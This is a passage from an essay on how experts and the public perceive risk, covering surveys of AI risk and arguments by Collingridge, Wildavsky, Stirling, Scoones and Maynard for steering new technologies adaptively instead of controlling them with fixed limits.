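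Many of the nine ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping measures with a few underlying ones. This reduced the ratings to two factors. Slovic called one "dread risk", which covers catastrophe, fatal consequences and lack of control, and the other "unknown risk", which covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to do harm. In his 1987 review of this work in *Science*, he reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more laypeople wanted strict regulation of it. He concluded that laypeople and experts often argue because they define risk differently, and that experts use the word to mean something close to expected deaths.

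### How far experts and the public really differ

Wright and colleagues think researchers have made far too much of this comparison. The idea that experts judge risks more accurately rests largely on those 15 people, who can't all have been experts on spray cans, mountain climbing and reactors. Participants were also told to judge the "risk of dying" across American society, but nobody told the lay groups that their answers would be compared with mortality figures. If the experts estimated deaths and the public judged something broader, the two groups were answering different questions.

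That criticism supports Slovic's view that the groups use the word "risk" differently. It also weakens any argument from the survey that risk is socially constructed in the strong sense, because people who answer different questions haven't disagreed about how large a risk is.

A later and much larger study suggests that the public knows more about death tolls than the early results implied. *Priorities for Preventive Action* (Friedman, 2014) examined why Americans' priorities often seem unrelated to how dangerous things are. About 3,000 people compared 100 life-threatening risks in pairs. Their beliefs about which risks kill more people correlated with actual mortality at 0.82 but explained little about which risks they wanted the government to tackle. Their judgements about which victims deserve protection, and about the proper role of government, mattered more. For example, a voter who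 wants more money spent on preventing murders than on preventing falls may know that falls kill more people.

Experts' judgements also depend on whether a hazard belongs to their own field. In Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg describes a survey of the public and of people working on nuclear waste. Most of the specialists were satisfied with the planned solution to the waste problem, but very few members of the public were. Yet the two groups gave the same ratings to other risks, including radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Slovic's surveys, reported in *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012), found a difference on radon. Most radiation experts considered radon and medical X-rays riskier than the public did, and nuclear power less risky.

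Sjöberg suggests that the specialists' familiarity with nuclear waste and their sense of competence explain their confidence. They might also be confident because they know more about how the waste is stored, or because they work for the industry. An opinion survey can't separate these explanations.

People can accept a technology even when they fear it. When Slovic and colleagues compared the United States with France, which gets most of its electricity from reactors, they were surprised to find that the French were at least as worried about nuclear power as Americans were. But the French saw more need for it and had more trust in the scientists, companies and officials who ran it. They were also more willing to leave the decision to experts and the authorities.

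### Sex, race and employer

James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz (1994) asked 1,512 Americans whether each of 25 hazards posed little or no, slight, moderate or high risk to society. For every hazard, more women than men answered "high". When the researchers also divided the sample by race, white men's average ratings were well below those of white women and of non-white men and women. Differences in income and education explained little of this gap.

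The effect came from about 30 per cent of the white men, who rated the risks extremely low. The other white men were not much different from everyone else. Slovic reports that 48 per cent of the low-rating men trusted government and industry to make the right decisions about technological risks, compared with 31 per cent of the other respondents. About half opposed letting local residents close a badly run nuclear plant, twice the proportion among the others. They were also more likely to think it acceptable to impose a very small risk on people without their consent.

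Slovic suggests that white men may see less risk because they create, manage and benefit from so much of the technology, though he acknowledges that the survey wasn't designed to test this. The differences between non-white men and women were small, so biology is an unlikely explanation. But the people who gave low ratings were also better educated than the rest, so they may simply have been better informed. Flynn and colleagues did not compare the ratings with any measure of harm, so their data can't show whether this minority underestimated the risks or the majority overestimated them.

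In surveys, female scientists rate risks higher than male scientists do, which counts against the idea that women rate risks higher because they know less science. Slovic and colleagues found that female members of the British Toxicological Society were far more likely than male members to call risks to society moderate or high. Another survey found the same difference among physical scientists asked about nuclear technology. Training evidently doesn't remove the difference, although men and women in the same profession may still differ in speciality, seniority and employer.

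Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found that toxicologists' answers about chemical risks also varied with whether they worked in industry, universities or government. The toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people, so the incinerator analyst would find her own profession split over how to use the results from rats. This is a scientific question, though, so better evidence could narrow the disagreement.

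### Feelings and wording

Ali Alhakami and Slovic (1994) observed that dangerous technologies tend to be useful, since people have little reason to put up with one that is both dangerous and useless. Yet when people rated technologies, they judged the ones they thought more beneficial to be less risky. Alhakami and Slovic attributed this to a general feeling of liking or disliking the technology. Someone who dislikes pesticides, for example, will tend to rate their risks high and their benefits low.

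Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) tested this by giving people less time to think, which strengthened the pattern. In a second study, telling people about the benefits of nuclear power lowered their ratings of its risk. How much electricity a reactor produces has no bearing on the chance of a meltdown, so the lower ratings look more like a mistake than a richer concept of risk.

In the best-known experiment on wording, Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky (1982) asked patients, physicians and business students to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. One version of the question gave these figures.

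| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Other participants saw the same figures expressed as deaths. Of every 100 patients, 10 die during or soon after surgery and none during radiation, and after five years 66 of the surgery patients and 78 of the radiation patients have died. Of the participants who saw survival figures, 18 per cent chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who saw deaths. The wording affected physicians at least as much as patients.

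Surgery offers better odds of living five years, but with a chance of dying on the operating table. People can reasonably disagree about whether to accept that trade-off, but it is the same in both versions. Because the researchers assigned people to the versions at random, the shift from 18 to 44 per cent can't reflect a difference in what the two groups valued.

A constructionist can cite this result to show that whoever words the question influences the decision, which applies Slovic's point about power to a new setting. The experiment shows that preferences are partly constructed, but it assumes that the odds of dying are not. McNeil and colleagues could attribute the shift to wording only because they knew those odds had not changed.

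### Worldviews

To test Douglas and Wildavsky's theory of how groups select dangers, the psychologist Karl Dake wrote questionnaires that measured how strongly a person favours hierarchy, individualism or equality. He found that the answers correlated with people's concerns about society.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues later developed a version of the theory called cultural cognition, according to which people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their group. They placed each person on two scales, one running from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. A "hierarchical individualist" accepts differences in status and wants people to look after themselves, and an "egalitarian communitarian" takes the opposite view on both.

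Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, used these scales in an experiment with about 1,500 American adults. They asked each participant to imagine a friend who was thinking of reading a book to help him make up his mind about an issue. The issues were climate change, the disposal of nuclear waste, and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. The participant saw the author's photograph, his qualifications and an excerpt from the book. The qualifications included a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers had invented the authors and written two excerpts for each, one describing a high risk and one a low risk. They randomly assigned which one a participant read.

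The participants then said whether the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. When he described climate change as a serious danger, 88 per cent of the egalitarian communitarians said he was, but only 23 per cent of the hierarchical individualists did. When the same man, with the same qualifications, played down the danger, the hierarchical individualists became much more willing to accept him as an expert and the egalitarian communitarians became less willing. The researchers found similar patterns for nuclear waste and guns.

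Kahan and colleagues think people on both sides can believe that most scientists agree with them because each side mainly counts those who share its view as experts. Greater knowledge of science doesn't seem to resolve the disagreement. In a 2012 study of 1,540 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that people with opposing worldviews disagreed more about climate change if they did well on questions about science and arithmetic.

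The experiment can also be interpreted in a way that gives the theory less support. Suppose a reader is already confident that the climate is warming dangerously. If she meets a professor who denies it, she has some reason to doubt his competence, just as she would doubt a geographer who put Oslo in Sweden. She may be reasoning sensibly from her earlier beliefs, without any wish to protect her group. The design can't rule this out, because the researchers randomly assigned the excerpts but not the participants' prior beliefs. Under either interpretation, one side can still be wrong about the climate.

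### Sjöberg's objection

Sjöberg (1998) argues that worldviews explain very little. In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, he gave Dake's questionnaires to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California, who also rated 36 concerns about society and 51 risks. On average, their worldviews accounted for 9.3 per cent of the variance (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) in ratings of the concerns and 3.4 per cent in ratings of the risks. European studies had produced about 5 per cent.

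Sjöberg reproduced the pattern of correlations that Dake reported, but took issue with their size. He also found that the correlations with worldviews were strongest for subjects such as poverty, racial injustice and civil liberties, and no stronger than average for technology. He concluded that cultural theory is probably just wrong.

His percentages make the effects sound smaller than they are. Predicting 9.3 per cent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. If half the population held some worldview and half the population were worried about some hazard, that correlation would mean that 65 per cent of those who held the worldview were worried, compared with 35 per cent of everyone else. The 3.4 per cent for risks corresponds to a split of about 59 to 41. Members of one church may also resemble each other more than Americans in general do, which would make any correlation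 harder to find.

Still, Sjöberg is right that most of the disagreement must come from other sources. He warned against comparing only extreme groups, and Kahan's figures of 88 and 23 per cent come from opposite corners of the two scales, leaving out people whose values are mixed. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan defends his approach on the grounds that it can explain and predict what people think about risks, even if it departs from Douglas and Wildavsky's original theory. By that standard, it is fair to ask how much of the variance his approach explains.

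Sjöberg's best predictor of how highly a person rated a given risk was how highly they rated all the others. Including it let him explain nearly half the variance in ratings. But this predictor also has a weakness, because it doesn't show whether people who rate most risks high are more worried or just tend to choose high numbers. If they are more worried, it doesn't explain why.

He had made a related criticism of Slovic's surveys in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996). Slovic's group usually averaged everybody's ratings of each hazard before looking for a pattern, and Sjöberg called the impressive fit a statistical illusion. If $r_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of hazard $j$, and $\bar r_j$ is the average rating of that hazard, then the variance has two parts:

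$$\operatorname{Var}(r_{ij}) = \operatorname{Var}(\bar r_j) + \operatorname{Var}(r_{ij} - \bar r_j)$$

Some of the variation in people's risk ratings comes from differences between hazards, and the rest comes from differences between people. Suppose, to use invented figures, that differences between hazards make up a quarter of the total variation and that dread predicts 80 per cent of that quarter. A researcher who looks only at the average rating for each hazard will report that dread explains 80 per cent of the variation. Across everyone's individual ratings, dread explains $0.8 \times 0.25$, or 20 per cent, which is about what Sjöberg found.

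Both figures can be useful. A minister needs the averages to judge whether voters will demand more regulation of reactors than of swimming pools. Understanding why two neighbours disagree about the reactor requires individual answers, which the characteristics of reactors do little to explain.

### Surveys about AI

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published the largest direct comparison of public and expert views on AI, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts in the second half of 2024, recruiting the experts from people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. About half of the public said they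 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15 per cent of the experts.

This resembles Sjöberg's result for nuclear waste, and it has the same difficulty. AI specialists know more about AI than most people do, but many also earn their living from it. The sexes differed here too, with 63 per cent of male experts and 36 per cent of female experts expecting a positive effect. Yet more than half of the experts and a similar share of the public worried that the government would regulate AI too little, so optimism about a technology doesn't imply opposition to controlling it.

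When Pew surveyed the public again in June 2025, 57 per cent rated the risks of AI to society as high, while 25 per cent rated its benefits as high. "Risks to society" could mean lost jobs, fake videos or an uncontrollable machine, so respondents who gave the same answer may have had different harms in mind.

Other surveys have asked about a single, specified harm. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median was 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause such an outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The second possibility is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Respondents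 favour round numbers, so a median can easily jump from 5 to 10, but the result suggests that many of them had no settled estimate.

Estimates from members of the public shifted far more with the way the question was asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, asked about the chance of extinction caused by AI in two ways. People who answered in percentages gave a median of a few per cent. Others, who first saw examples of rare events expressed as odds, such as the chance of being killed by lightning, gave a median below one in a million.

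### Forecasters who argued with each other

The institute also wanted to know whether people would agree if they had enough time to discuss their reasons. Between June and October 2022, it held a tournament with 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. They could win prizes for good arguments as well as for accuracy.

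After months of debate, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.1 and 12 per cent. The debate had brought the two groups only a little closer together.

In a follow-up published in 2024, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical examine their disagreement for eight weeks. The median estimate of extinction by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent among the worried and rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The two groups disagreed less about the longer term. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance to some very bad outcome involving AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent.

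In these disagreements, the two sides differed over how likely one specified event is. The organisers defined extinction and named a date, so, unlike the League of Women Voters and the engineers, the two sides could not have been counting different harms or weighting the same harm differently. Extinction is also a one-off event with no relevant record, and the best case for the strong sense concerned such events.

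The institute's more recent work covers less extreme questions. In 2025 it began publishing forecasts from a standing panel of several hundred experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as electricity or the car did in the twentieth century. Superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts on most questions, while the public tended to expect less change.

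### Disagreement and accuracy

Surveys that find a link between people's risk ratings and their sex, job or politics can help explain how people judge risk, but they don't show that a risk has no actual size. Similarly, if short witnesses to a bank robbery remembered the thief as taller than tall witnesses did, a psychologist could learn about memory from this, but it wouldn't show that the thief had no particular height. Finding out whether some judgements of risk are better than others requires comparing them with what happens.

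One can respect public opinion and still make that comparison. The science writer Anita Makri argues in Undark's *To Sway Science Skeptics, First Listen to Them* that the public has legitimate concerns that experts may miss, but that this doesn't make the public right, or more correct than the experts. Slovic found both wisdom and error in public attitudes.

When researchers compare experts with lay people, the experts don't always judge risk more accurately. In 2002, Wright and two colleagues asked life insurance underwriters and students to estimate how often various events kill people. Both groups put the causes of death in roughly the right order but overestimated the numbers. The students' direct estimates were as good as the underwriters'. When comparing two causes at a time, the underwriters were better at estimating how many times more likely one was than the other.

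Wright and colleagues think experts do well only when they make judgements within their field and regularly find out whether they were right. American weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and for some kinds of weather their probabilities were more accurate than the statistical models available to them. An underwriter may approve a policy and not learn for twenty years that it was a poor decision. Specialists in major nuclear accidents may get no feedback at all. Wright and colleagues say that when there are no outcomes to check, an analyst can test only whether someone's probabilities are consistent with each other. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts failed this test as a group.

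In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's shorter-term questions that had been resolved. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Over all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and disease, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others, so the scores give no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent or the experts' 3 per cent.

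## Arguments for navigating instead of controlling

Forecasters disagree so widely about the chance that AI will cause human extinction that a government trying to keep this risk below some limit can't tell whether the risk is already above it. People who argue for navigation think new technologies often put governments in this position, so they look for ways to act sensibly without a reliable forecast. They disagree about who should steer and whether stopping is an option.

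### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the argument its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the central passage. While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow". In Henry Ford's day, American towns could have planned for fewer cars at little cost, but they had no reason to. Fifty years later they had good reasons, but millions of people lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

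The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why the two halves of the dilemma go together. The effects of a technology, including its harms, become evident only once companies have turned it into products and many people have built it into their lives, and these same developments make the technology hard to change.

Collingridge's solution relies on judging how hard a decision would be to undo, which people can do even at an early stage, without predicting its effects. He called a decision "corrigible" if people would discover a mistake quickly, suffer little from it in the meantime and be able to reverse it cheaply.

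Suppose an electricity company expects demand to grow. It could spend ten years building one huge power station, or add a small one each year. If demand stops growing in the fourth year, a company that chose small stations can stop ordering them, but one that chose the huge station is left with an unfinished plant and a large debt. Collingridge treated long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs that a technology is inflexible. He applied them to nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. Small stations may produce more expensive electricity, but he thought flexibility was often worth the extra cost.

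Collingridge also explained how planners can fail to notice a mistake. Planners who fear blackouts more than spare capacity build enough power stations to meet a high forecast of demand. Because electricity is plentiful, people use more of it, and the forecast comes true. He called this the "hedging circle".

Collingridge's rule is stricter than the word "navigation" suggests. Genus and Stirling report that he thought people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. For example, a company that publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can't recall the copies people have downloaded. On his view, this counts against publishing them even before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. For irreversible steps, his advice can come close to the prohibition that supporters of firm control want.

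Genus and Stirling think the rule works less well for problems such as climate change, which seem to call for large and rapid changes. A country that replaced its coal plants one cautious step at a time could keep its options open and still act too late. They suggest that small changes can add up to a radical one, but admit that this doesn't fully remove the difficulty.

### Anticipation and resilience

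Aaron Wildavsky, who had written *Risk and Culture* with Mary Douglas, made a different case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted "anticipation", predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with "resilience", coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He thought anticipation worked well when people could predict a danger and knew how to prevent it. Otherwise he preferred building up resources that help in many kinds of emergency, such as wealth and knowledge. For example, a city that spends its whole reserve on flood walls will have no money left to respond to an epidemic.

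Wildavsky mainly opposed the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new until they have shown it to be harmless. He argued that this demand makes people less safe, because new things also prevent harm. If a regulator keeps a useful drug off the market for five years, some patients avoid its side effects, but others die of the disease it would have cured. Precautions can also be dangerous. Each safety device added to a reactor is another part that can fail, and the workers who inspect it may receive extra radiation.

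This argument works best for many small, independent trials. It doesn't apply to a trial that could destroy the resources a society would need to recover. Wildavsky was also concerned with the safety of society as a whole, and a society can learn from a poisoning without helping the people who were poisoned.

Wildavsky and Collingridge both valued trial and error, but they disagreed about competition. Wildavsky trusted decentralised markets to reveal mistakes. Collingridge thought that competition between firms or countries could hide them, because rivals who are all trying to perfect the same technology stop looking for alternatives.

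### Choosing a method by what is unknown

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex and co-wrote the article on Collingridge, thinks the right method depends on what people don't know. His matrix sorts risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance by whether people have firm knowledge of the possible outcomes and of their likelihoods, and he has suggested methods for each.

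| | Outcomes known and agreed | Outcomes unknown or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods known** | Risk: risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis | Ambiguity: public deliberation, multicriteria mapping |
| **Likelihoods not known** | Uncertainty: scenarios, sensitivity tests | Ignorance: monitoring, reversible commitments, a variety of technologies |

Scoones (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, gives bridge building as a case where risk assessment works well. Engineers know how bridges fail and have good data on the strength of steel. Without such data, they could run a sensitivity test, changing one assumption at a time to see whether the bridge would still stand.

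Stirling compiled 63 studies of the health and environmental risks of energy technologies. Most gave a fairly narrow range of results, but the ranges differed enormously from study to study. A minister who had read only one might have thought the matter settled, even though the full set gave no clear basis for a choice. *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, from the STEPS Centre, which Stirling co-directed, adds that interested parties have a strong incentive to pick whichever assumptions produce the number they want.

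Ambiguity requires a different approach, because the parties disagree about what matters. In multicriteria mapping, each participant chooses their own criteria, scores every option against them and decides how much each criterion counts. The researchers compare the results without averaging them. Stirling used the method to study opinions on genetically modified crops. According to Scoones, British civil servants told him before a meeting at the Cabinet Office not to show the minister, Mo Mowlam, how widely the results varied. Mowlam wanted to see the variation because she had recently been responsible for Northern Ireland and was used to irreconcilable views.

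No method can list outcomes that nobody has thought of. Stirling's advice for ignorance is therefore much like Collingridge's: to keep watching, to avoid commitments that are hard to reverse and not to rely on one technology.

Kaplan and Garrick would have rejected the bottom row of the matrix, since they thought an analyst could always produce a probability. Stirling doesn't deny that an analyst can write down a number, but in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012) he objects that it has no firm basis under strict uncertainty.

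This dispute may matter less than either side thinks, because even someone who assigns a probability to everything can have good reason to start small and learn. In the earlier example of the two urns, an analyst can put the chance of red at one half for both. Suppose she then draws a red ball from each and puts it back. Her estimate stays at one half for the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls. For the other urn, it rises to about two thirds if she began by treating every possible mix as equally likely. She therefore has a reason to make a few draws from the second urn before betting much on it, but no such reason with the first.

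A more practical difficulty is that people can disagree about which part of the matrix describes their situation. A chemical company can argue that the science is too uncertain to justify a ban, but say when it applies for a licence that the risk is small and well understood.

### Herders, farmers and grid operators

Ian Scoones, of the Institute of Development Studies in Brighton, has studied African farmers and herders for almost forty years. In his book he argues that governments treat too many problems as calculable risks, and that they could learn from people who have always had to live with uncertainty. In his view, navigating also requires people to negotiate the destination, because no single version of progress suits everyone.

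One of his examples comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria after radioactive material from Chernobyl fell on their land. The government's scientists assumed they could predict and control the problem. The farmers expected that predictions would often fail, and prided themselves on their ability to adapt. Scoones found similar attitudes among herders in northern Kenya, who prepare for drought by consulting traditional forecasters as well as satellite-based weather reports.

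He wants institutions to work more like this. For disasters, he recommends money that officials can release at short notice, plans that cover several scenarios, and support for the ways neighbours already help each other. He thinks governments depend too much on predictive models, rigid procedures and insurance.

Scoones calls the evidence for such a change "incontrovertible", which is too strong. Most of his cases come from places where he or his colleagues have worked. They show that skilled people can cope with surprises, but he doesn't systematically compare these cases with similar places under firmer control. He also acknowledges that these practices sometimes fail.

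Another of his examples fits his argument less well than he suggests. He admires the "reliability professionals" who keep California's electricity supply running, often by relying on experience and improvising. But they improvise to keep the grid's frequency very close to 60 hertz, a figure they can't renegotiate with their customers. They navigate to stay within a fixed limit, so they need both navigation and control.

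### Responsible innovation

A herder can change course quickly because the person who watches the weather also moves the animals. In a large organisation, different people do the research, notice the problems and control the money. Responsible innovation is an attempt to connect these tasks. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out its four parts in 2013.

- **Anticipation** means exploring what a technology might lead to, including effects that nobody intends, without claiming to predict which will happen.
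- **Reflexivity** means that researchers, funders and regulators examine their own motives and assumptions.
- **Inclusion** means bringing in people who don't usually have a say, early enough for them to make a difference.
- **Responsiveness** means being able and willing to change direction because of what the other three have revealed.

British research councils tried this approach on a project called SPICE, which studied whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the planet. The researchers wanted to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. An ordinary risk assessment would have found little danger in spraying water, but the funders also asked an independent panel to consider whether the team had thought through how the technology might be used and had found out what the public thought of it. The funders postponed the test in 2011, and the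 project's leader cancelled it the following year, partly because of a patent application that raised a conflict of interest.

The councils had the power to withhold permission, and without it responsiveness would have been only a good intention. Genus and Stirling complain that advocates of responsible innovation pay too little attention to this. Organisers choose whom to invite, and the important decisions are often made elsewhere. Participants may then end up discussing only how to carry out a project that powerful people have already chosen.

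### What risk innovation involves

Maynard's plan for AI includes both risk innovation and responsible innovation. In 2015, CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, announced an early seminar on risk innovation. The announcement, *Why we need Risk Innovation*, described many of the tools for assessing and managing risk as "hopelessly outdated". It gave several examples of technologies combining in ways that existing rules don't cover, such as the use of AI to help design organisms.

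In his 2023 slides, Maynard explains the problem by comparing two periods of time. One is how long the consequences of a technology take to appear, and the other is how long people need to find solutions to them. For most of history, he thinks, the consequences took much longer:

$$T_{\text{consequences}} \gg T_{\text{innovation}}$$

Under those conditions, trial and error works. He suggests that AI could reverse the inequality, so that harm arrives before anyone can respond.

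If Maynard is right, careful watching is not enough. A captain whose ship needs a kilometre to turn can't avoid a rock 500 metres ahead, however long she has been watching. She needs a ship that turns faster or a lower speed. Maynard's "agile regulation", which includes experimental rules and better cooperation between regulators, corresponds to the ship that turns faster. But his reasoning supports slower development equally well, since that would give people more time to respond.

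Risk innovation itself begins with the question of what people value. Maynard's slides include a planner, a worksheet from 2019 with three steps:

1. The people running an organisation write down three things that matter to each of four groups: the organisation, its investors, its customers and the community. They then choose two or three of these to concentrate on.
2. They look through a list of 18 "orphan risks", which are threats that tend to go unaddressed because they are complex or no standard tools exist for dealing with them. The list includes loss of agency, bad actors, reputation and "black swan" events, which are rare and catastrophic surprises. They select the ones that could damage what they have chosen, and describe how.
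3. They plan a few small actions for the next three months, then review the results and start again.

Maynard filled in part of the planner for an imaginary AI company governed by a non-profit. The description fits OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive a month earlier, though he returned within days.

| Group | What Maynard thinks it values |
|---|---|
| The company | Excellent research, safety and ethical standards, sustainability and growth |
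| Investors | Financial returns, impact and legacy, reduced risk |
| Customers | Advanced tools, reliability and trust, new capabilities |
| Communities | Fair access, social progress, responsible innovation |

He selected eight orphan risks for this company: ethics, public perception, social justice, loss of agency, black swan events, regulation, organisational culture, and reputation and trust. An engineer who assessed only the chance of technical failure would miss most of them. For instance, a dispute about the company's culture could drive away the researchers its safety standards depend on.

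The example also shows that the planner has no rule for what to do when investors' desire for returns conflicts with the company's desire for high safety standards. The company's staff fill in what the community values, which is a much weaker form of inclusion than asking the community. The suggested actions are small, such as reading an article, writing a blog post or talking to a customer. They are reasonable ways to begin thinking about a neglected problem, but they offer little protection against a black swan event.

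Maynard also counts the value people lose by not acting. According to his slides, careless AI development threatens what people value now, and developing it too slowly threatens what they hope to have later. For education, he lists unfair advantages for some students and a decline in critical thinking as threats. He sets these against personalised teaching for large numbers of students and a chance to rethink how people learn.

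Delay can do harm, as Wildavsky's example of the drug shows. But nobody can check the benefits of a product that doesn't exist, and the company that wants to sell it has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. The harms of a product already in use are easier to check. A teacher, for example, can find out whether her pupils are copying their essays from a chatbot.

### The prediction that nobody can stop AI

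In January 2024, ASU News published Maynard's remark that people can't stop transformative AI and can only steer it. It also quoted him on the need to "steer the inevitable towards outcomes that are desirable". He lists this among his "base assumptions" in the slides, but doesn't argue for it there.

The remark is a prediction about what companies and governments will do. It could be true because too many of them want the technology and no treaty would hold them all back. It could also be false, and if enough officials believed it, they might not try to negotiate a treaty that would have worked. AI companies paused some of their training in 2026, but a temporary pause doesn't show that anyone could stop the technology for good.

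Maynard's method doesn't depend on the prediction that AI can't be stopped, so someone who rejects that prediction may still find risk innovation useful. A company could use the planner and decide to cancel a product, and a parliament could list what its citizens value and decide to ban one. Collingridge gave similar advice about small steps, without assuming that every technology must arrive. Even if the prediction is true, risk innovation may not be the best way to steer AI.

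### Who carries the risk

Institutions also use the word "navigate" when they want other people to look after themselves. In *Who bears the risk?*, Schneider describes a surgeon who asked her which of two techniques to use on her daughter. She told him to choose whichever he thought safest and most likely to succeed, since he was the doctor. Scholars call this shifting of responsibility "responsibilisation". Schneider quotes one of them, Tina Besley, who wrote that it makes individuals "morally responsible for navigating the social realm".

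Schneider's essay is about risk in general, but her example of online fraud resembles the problems of AI. The bank TSB found that 80 per cent of fraud took place through Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. In its 2023 strategy, the British government dropped plans to make technology companies compensate victims and chose a voluntary charter instead. Customers therefore had to become better at spotting fraud. Schneider points out that such arrangements favour people who are well educated or can ask a doctor or an investment manager for advice.

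British actuaries have found a similar pattern in other parts of life. The David Hume Institute's *How broad are your shoulders?* describes their research on what they call the "Great Risk Transfer" from organisations to individuals. For example, if the stock market falls, an employer that promised a fixed pension bears the loss, but an employee with a personal pension pot bears it herself.

Scoones answers part of this objection well. He rejects individual and market-based responses to uncertainty, and wants people to share the burden through mutual support and public institutions. But he says more about who should take part in decisions than about who should pay when they turn out badly. If farmers, officials, companies and scientists all help to choose a course, each of them can later blame the others. Genus and Stirling note that most writers on responsible innovation neglect accountability.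 Navigation does not itself assign liability, but a law compatible with it could do so by making developers pay for any harm, whatever process they had followed.

### Whether the journey has to continue

Talk of navigating AI can favour developers, because it assumes that people want AI to be developed and leaves only the way it is developed open to discussion. Maynard's remark about the inevitable has this effect, and so does his listing regulation among the threats to the company. Genus and Stirling similarly criticise European innovation policy, which they say tends to start with the technologies that established interests favour and then look for problems those technologies might solve.

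Collingridge would reply that a decision is corrigible only if people can reverse it, so navigating risk must include the option of going back. The SPICE experiment, for example, didn't go ahead. Collingridge also thought that the groups affected should share power and that each should have a veto, which would let any of them stop a project before it starts.

This reply runs into Collingridge's own dilemma. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI system one department at a time and can cancel the contract after each step. By the tenth department, it has retrained its doctors, stopped employing the people who used to do the work and thrown away the old equipment. The managers could have reversed each step when they took it, but they can no longer reverse all ten. A veto held by patients or staff could prevent this, but Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to identify the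 affected groups or how they would get so much power.

### Whether a regulator can enforce it

A factory inspector can measure whether the air in a workshop contains more solvent vapour than the law allows, but not whether the owner is reflexive. If the rules tell companies only to anticipate, listen and adapt, a careless company can hold a few meetings and claim to have complied.

A limit can be open to revision and still be binding today. A town council may change a speed limit every year, but the police can still fine anyone who breaks the current one. Regulators can also use an adaptive plan, which sets out in advance what changes they will make in response to particular observations. For a factory where workers are exposed to a harmful vapour, the plan might include a rule that an inspector can enforce, such as halving the legal limit for the vapour if more than two workers in a thousand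 show signs of liver damage.

Fixed limits can also fail to protect people. Genus and Stirling mention Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. He dominated research on the subject so much that his findings determined the official threshold for safe exposure. The threshold was wrong, so inspectors who enforced it were controlling exposure without keeping people safe. A planned review by scientists independent of Kehoe might have revealed the mistake sooner.

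Adaptive plans still don't fully meet the objection. A trigger helps only if the harm shows up in time, and a cancer that takes twenty years to develop won't trigger anything until then. Companies will also press hardest to revise a limit when it starts to cost them money. Legislators can guard against this by specifying the triggers in detail and not letting the companies rewrite them, but then they are fixing much more in advance, as they would under control.

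## Formal models of fixed and adaptive plans

A government that chooses an adaptive plan never finds out how a fixed plan would have worked instead. Modellers can compare the two by running both repeatedly in the same simulated world. In their models, an adaptive plan can do better than any fixed one, but only if people notice the harm while they can still stop it.

### Releasing an AI system in stages

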